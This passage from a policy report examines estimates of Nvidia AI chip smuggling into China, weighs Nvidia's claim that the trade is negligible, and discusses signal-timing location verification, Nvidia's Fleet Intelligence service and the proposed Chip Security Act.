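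Each group that made a case-based estimate borrowed from the one before, so the estimates are not independent. The 240,000 chips that The Information attributed to Alice Huang's network would be about half of Epoch AI's count. If they all reached China, either that network dominated the trade or Epoch AI's central figure is too low.

### Nvidia's sales, China's chips and one training run

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, 480,000 H100-equivalents, looks small or large depending on the comparison.

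The smuggled volume is small compared with Nvidia's output. Nvidia shipped 2,957,362 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone, according to Epoch AI data cited by Duprey (2026) in *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If Nvidia's shipments grew at that rate, they totaled about 8.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and smuggled chips made up about 5.5% of them. At the same growth rate, Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 22 million H100-equivalents, and the same number of smuggled chips would be 2.2% of it.

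The comparison in dollars is similar. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia earned $111 billion from computing chips and systems in the nine months to October 2025, or $37 billion a quarter. The $1 billion that the Financial Times found was 2.7% of the quarterly figure, and that $1 billion included the server makers' and smugglers' margins. Nvidia's chips were also in short supply, so it could probably have sold the smuggled ones to other buyers. Apart from the legal risk, smuggling hardly matters to an investor.

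China has far fewer chips than Nvidia makes. ChinaTalk divides the computing power available to Chinese companies into four parts:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

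On these figures, smuggling supplied 16% of the total and 25% of what was physically in China. Using Epoch AI's 660,000 instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000 raises the share inside China to a third. Across Epoch AI's full range, that share runs from a little under a fifth to more than half.

The total is uncertain too, but two checks give some confidence in it. A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, worked backwards from what Chinese models would need for training and daily use, and also got about 2.8 million. A reader of the article pointed to a speech, published by China's National Data Administration, that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If this figure counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places in the country.

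A single training run needs even fewer chips. Will DePue's best estimate is that Kimi K3, one of China's leading models, was trained on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs. Three thousand Blackwells are equivalent to about 7,500 H100s, so the chips smuggled in 2025 would fill 64 clusters of that size.

| Compared with | Size in H100-equivalents | Lava's 32 chips (73) | Financial Times (44,000) | Epoch AI for 2025 (480,000) |
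|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2025 | 8.7 million | 0.0008% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| AI chips in China at the end of 2025 | 2.0 million | 0.004% | 2% | 24% |
| Cluster for Kimi K3 | 7,500 | 1% | 6 clusters | 64 clusters |

The last row makes smuggling look more powerful than it is. Dealers sold much of the hardware in small lots, and chips scattered among hundreds of buyers cannot work together on one model. An AI company also needs chips for experiments and for serving its users, often far more than for the final training run. Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what xAI, a single American lab, had at the end of 2025. Still, some orders have been large enough to matter. One broker's 2,400 H100s would have outnumbered the 2,048 weaker H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3.

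Lava's 32 chips are a trivial number in every row of the table, so Nvidia would be right to dismiss them on quantity alone. Smuggled chips as a whole are a small part of Nvidia's business but, by the central estimates, a large part of the computing power in China.

### The case for Nvidia's view

Nvidia can argue that Chinese companies have better sources of computing power than smuggled chips, so stopping smuggling would change little. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips passed half of the home market in 2026. Analysts expect that share to keep rising (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). The state also wants this growth, and can direct its own data centres to buy domestic chips more easily than grey-market ones.

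Legal imports could quickly overtake smuggling. If Beijing let in the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, the mainland would gain almost as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered in two years. On this view, Beijing's policy limits China's computing power more than American enforcement does.

ChinaTalk estimated that rental abroad was already more than twice the size of smuggling. In October ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that rental abroad would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A company that can rent a well-maintained B300 in Malaysia has little reason to pay $400,000 for one without a warranty. If smugglers had stopped in 2025, many of their customers would have rented instead, so the effect of smuggling on Chinese AI was smaller than its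 share of the chips.

Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents may also overstate the share that comes from smuggled chips, because it can undercount the export-compliant H20. The H20 has only 15% of an H100's speed but a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running finished models. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies bought a million export-compliant Nvidia GPUs in a single year. If those were H20s, they would count as only 150,000 H100-equivalents, although they could have served far more users than 150,000 H100s.

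The trade may be shrinking. Epoch AI's totals end in 2025, before the arrests in Taiwan and New York, and prices have risen since then, which suggests that fewer chips are getting through relative to demand. China could have a large stock of chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 even if few are arriving now.

### The case against it

Chinese factories cannot yet replace Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the total output of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, at about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling averaged 120,000 a quarter in 2025, so smugglers may have supplied China with nearly as much computing power as Huawei did.

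Published specifications probably overstate the performance of Chinese chips, too. ChinaTalk doubts that they all deliver their promised speed, and their software is less mature than Nvidia's. Of 22 notable models that CNAS counted as developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. That has begun to change, and China Telecom has trained models of its own on Chinese chips, but Li's article still describes Nvidia as dominant in frontier training. Smuggled chips therefore probably make up a larger share of the hardware in China that can train a leading model than of all AI hardware there.

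Most of the legal H200s have not reached mainland China. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 had entered by November 2026, a twelfth of what smugglers may have delivered in 2025 alone. The chips in Hong Kong could follow if Beijing changed its mind, but Nvidia's remark was about the present.

Rental was the best alternative until the November rule made large foreign clusters much harder to obtain, but it was never a full substitute. A military laboratory is unlikely to want to run secret work on a foreign company's servers, and the US conditions on H200s exclude military users. A grey-market dealer willing to sell to Russians and Iranians probably does not check whether a buyer is military.

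China's overall shortage makes each smuggled chip more valuable. China has 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips, according to Epoch AI figures reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Adding one B300 to a large American cluster makes very little difference, but a Chinese lab that otherwise has H20s would need about 15 H20s to match the B300's 8-bit speed. Customers who pay five times the American price evidently consider the chips important.

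Nvidia's claim can also be tested without assuming a detection rate. If "a drop in the bucket" means less than 5% of the AI computing power in China, the smuggled total would have to be below 72,000 H100-equivalents, given about 1.36 million from domestic factories and legal imports. The three months covered by the Financial Times account for 31,000 to 44,000 of that. The servers that Greg Lui allegedly shipped from California add about 8,500, and Epoch AI's entries for Aperia and one smaller case add another 15,600. If the allegations are true, these come to between 55,000 and 68,000. The claim could then hold only if reporters and prosecutors had already found almost all the smuggling, and if hardly any of OBON's other servers or Megaspeed's missing chips had gone to China.

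## Whether chips could report their own location

Lava could not establish where the 32 B300s were, because anyone can copy or forward the text on an open monitoring page. A chip that could prove its identity and rough position would remove most of that doubt. Location verification is any technical method of checking which country or region a chip is operating in. The US government does not routinely use any such method. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that export officials have no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first shipment.

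### Timing a signed reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers signal delay the most promising basis for a check. The procedure has five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key, a secret number that stays inside the hardware, and keeps the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot forge them.
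2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number (the challenge) and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid one shows that this particular chip replied, and because the number is new, nobody can have recorded the reply earlier.
5. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

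Light travels through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. A 10-millisecond round trip allows at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the landmark.

Suppose a seller declares that a server is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. A direct fibre would allow a reply in just over 3 milliseconds, and a real network might take 5 to 10. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would need nearly 20 milliseconds. A reply from Shanghai would need about 38. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out both Hainan and Shanghai.

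Taiwan is a harder case because the mainland city of Fuzhou is only about 250 km from Taipei. A landmark in Taipei would need a reply in under 2.5 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in Fuzhou, and the time the chip takes to sign its reply could use up most of that. One solution is for the chip to send a very quick response first and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

Cables rarely run straight and every router adds some delay, so the true distance is usually well below the maximum. Replies to several landmarks narrow the chip's possible location to the area where their circles overlap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish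 two neighbouring data centres in Singapore, so the method could miss a server that moved from a Singaporean firm to a Chinese-owned one nearby.

Satellite positioning is more precise, but IAPS considers it easier to fake. CSET's September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips* assessed whether the available methods are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspection met all four criteria, co-author Jacob Feldgoise said in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a CSET interview. Video inspections, satellite positioning and inventory software were not secure enough.

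### Delay, relays and disconnection

A reply cannot travel faster than light, so a quick one proves that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply proves very little, because it could have come from Shanghai or from Kuala Lumpur over a congested line, and an operator can also delay it deliberately. The landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest result, which removes most of the delay caused by ordinary congestion.

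This makes the method much better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it has been smuggled. Proving that a chip is in Shanghai would require a landmark near Shanghai to receive a quick reply from it, and China is unlikely to host a landmark for American regulators. In most smuggling cases, investigators would learn only that they could not confirm the chip was in its approved location.

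Relays are less of a problem here than in Lava's scan. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur passes the challenge on to a chip in Shanghai, the signal still has to travel the full distance, so the reply arrives late. A radio link would help the relay a little, because signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. A chip up to 1,500 km away could then reply within the 10-millisecond limit, but Hainan is farther than that.

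The private key is a more serious weakness. If someone extracted it, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could produce the chip's signatures while the chip itself ran in China. Extraction should be difficult, and if every chip had its own key, a smuggler would have to extract each one separately unless the design had a general flaw. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that an adversary with enough money and skill could fake a permitted location.

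Disconnecting a chip is far simpler. A chip with no route to the landmark sends no reply, but it may be disconnected because of a fault, maintenance, a customer who isolates sensitive machines, or smuggling. Missing replies are useful only to someone who has a list of which chips should reply and from where. IAPS therefore recommended combining the timing check with a central chip registry. CSET would make one body responsible for each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands, and would have a certified third party run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia would have a conflict because it could lose a customer if an alarm were raised.

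CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. The results depend on the researchers' assumptions. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up the leads from signal timing, and warns that the method's shortcomings "have received insufficient attention to date".

A signed challenge would also improve inspections. Prosecutors in New York say smugglers set up dummy servers for a Commerce Department visit. A dummy without a working GPU has no key, so it could not have signed the challenge.

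But timing checks cannot establish who is using a chip. The 2,304 GPUs that INF Tech rented in Jakarta would have passed every one, because they were where the seller had declared them to be.

### What Nvidia offers

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that offers a partial form of location reporting. Nvidia described it then as "an opt-in, customer-installed service". It told Wccftech that the software could indicate the country in which a chip was operating. Reuters reported at the time that the software would estimate location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

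The operator installs a small software agent on each GPU server and enrols the server with Nvidia. The agent then sends readings to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts, where the operator can view its machines by physical or cloud location. The service is free and the agent's code is open. The agent works with DCGM, the Nvidia software that produces the readings on the pages Lava found. Whoever runs the 32 B300s could therefore enrol them with little technical work, but doing so would report them to Nvidia.

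Fleet Intelligence also checks identity through attestation, in which the GPU signs evidence about itself and a remote Nvidia service verifies the signature. This is much stronger evidence of identity than the UUID on an open page, which anyone can copy, but it doesn't show where the chip is. Attestation works only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Owners can enrol Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but without the signed identity check. By Epoch AI's figures, most of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 were older than Blackwell, so attestation can't identify them.

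On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's closed session with House members, Nvidia said it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" (foreign companies that rent out GPUs) to use Fleet Intelligence. This would let them verify the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as a duty to prove where the GPUs are. Nvidia also said it would continue to check machines at customers' sites after delivery.

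The announcement gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for a company that refuses. The service apparently remains voluntary for everyone else, including American cloud companies and foreign universities. Even among neoclouds, the requirement can work only if Nvidia compares the enrolled chips with the ones it and the server makers have sold. Otherwise, a company that bought 100 servers and enrolled 96 would look compliant.

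Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is less than a tenth of the number it shipped in the last quarter of 2025, even if every chip shipped was a Blackwell.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version gave exporters 180 days to equip advanced chips with location verification, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. That version also required exporters to report any chip they learned had been diverted or tampered with.

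The bill's text has since become more flexible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provision, under which the commerce secretary must, within a year of enactment, require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as is practicable.

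That mechanism need not be in the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft with a similar menu, lists the options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic certificates from an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips;
- signal timing through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the secretary approves.

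If the secretary chose audits, the law could take full effect without any chip reporting its location. Rehman, who stresses that she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could remove incriminating items before the auditors came. The objection is sound, and the New York case suggests that a company warned of a visit could also set up dummies in place of missing servers.

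In July, Senate leaders prepared to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Licences for such sales are already almost certain to be refused, but the act would put the ban into law.

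Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, the day Huang testified to his committee (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). His was the last approval the package needed from the lawmakers negotiating it, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures had a good chance of becoming law. But on 4 December the final text was still to come, and the negotiators could still change the March wording.

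A separate measure, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people to report smuggling. The Senate passed it unanimously in May, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (2026). Warehouse workers, for example, could report servers leaving in unmarked boxes before any chip missed a timing check.

Nvidia's position on compulsory tracking is less clear than its position on smuggling. Its trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the Chip Security Act in March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said the opposite. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".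 Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later fits his account better than the trade body's, since a company would be unlikely to impose a tool on foreign customers if it thought the tool unworkable.

### Beijing and the fear of a hidden switch

Chinese regulators object to remote shutdown as well as tracking. When the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over supposed back doors in the H20, it cited American legislators' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts, whom it did not name, had said Nvidia's technology for remote shutdown was mature. A year later Beijing called the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as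 threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

Nvidia denied the accusation within days. In a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2025), it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit such features. It gave the same assurance about the location software in December. The Chinese authorities have not published evidence of a hidden switch in an Nvidia chip.

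Signal timing is technically different from a kill switch, because a chip answers a challenge by signing a number, which gives the landmark no access to the customer's data and no way to stop the chip. But Beijing has some reason to worry. Once chips must answer a foreign server, a later rule could require them to slow down or stop unless they receive regular permission. Outsiders can read the code of Nvidia's agent but cannot inspect the chip's closed firmware in the same way. The March text of the Chip Security Act covers chips exported to any foreign country, so it could also apply to lawful H200s in China. Even a check used only to verify location would then show Washington where Chinese data centres are.

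Some American critics share part of this concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the required location features could create vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips, including those of US allies. The flaw Lava found in DCGM Exporter gives this argument some support. It affected the monitoring software, not the GPUs, but a compulsory program on millions of chips would attract attackers much more. A simple reply to a signed challenge is easier to secure than a service that also collects data on load, temperature and faults, which is a reason to keep location checks separate from monitoring.

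### Which systems would have flagged the 32 B300s

Somebody probably moved the B300s after Blackwell Ultra servers reached customers in mid-2025 and before Lava's last known scan in May 2026. The table assumes that the chips are in China and that a company elsewhere in Asia first bought them.

| System | Status at the time | When it could have raised an alarm | If the operator did not cooperate |
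|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker hidden in the shipment | Officials used it on selected shipments | In transit | Still works unless someone finds it |
| Inspection after delivery | In use on some sites | At the declared site, once the servers had left | Dummies or a refusal could hide the loss, though a refusal is itself a lead |
| Fleet Intelligence as an option | Announced in December 2025 | When an enrolled server connected from China | No alarm |
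| Fleet Intelligence as a requirement for foreign neoclouds | Announced in November 2026 | When servers were missing from the enrolled list or stopped reporting | Depends on whether Nvidia checks the list against sales |
| Compulsory timing check with a central registry | Does not exist | At the first late or missing reply | The missing reply is the alarm |

The hidden trackers are the only system in the table that could have caught the servers before they reached China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put them in shipments they considered high-risk. But a tracker in a box or a server chassis follows that box or chassis rather than the GPU itself, and someone who repacks the machines may find it. Officials also have to suspect a shipment in advance, and there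 is no public sign that they suspected this one.

Fleet Intelligence would almost certainly have missed the chips. It did not exist for part of the period and was optional afterwards. A company with banned servers had no reason to enrol them with the manufacturer, though it apparently ran Nvidia's other free tools. The November 2026 requirement would have helped only if the first buyer was a neocloud. It might not have applied if the servers had come from a group like the one in Taiwan, which allegedly claimed to be installing servers in a rented facility.

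A compulsory timing check would have had a good chance of catching these servers. They seem to have accepted connections from the public internet, since Lava could read their pages. If the seller had declared them in Kuala Lumpur while they were in Shanghai, no reply could have reached a Singapore landmark in under 38 milliseconds. If the operator had blocked the challenge, the registry would have shown 32 chips from one order as missing. Either result would have come within days of the move and included the buyer's name, whereas Lava found the chips by chance and had no invoice.

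The same check would also have tested the innocent explanation, that the B300s were in Malaysia and a computer in Shanghai was only republishing their readings. In that case, the chips could have responded to a landmark server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, which would have cleared the owner of moving them to China.

The Chip Security Act will probably not help with these chips. If Congress enacts it in December 2026 with the March deadline, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to set the requirement. The requirement applies to chips that are "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred", so it seems not to cover servers that stay where they are. As Blackwell chips, the B300s can already sign proof of their identity, so an owner who says they are outside China could enrol them and let Nvidia time the replies. American officials can't force a company in China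 to do this. Without its cooperation, they would have to trace the chips through Nvidia's sales records and the UUIDs that Lava presumably recorded.
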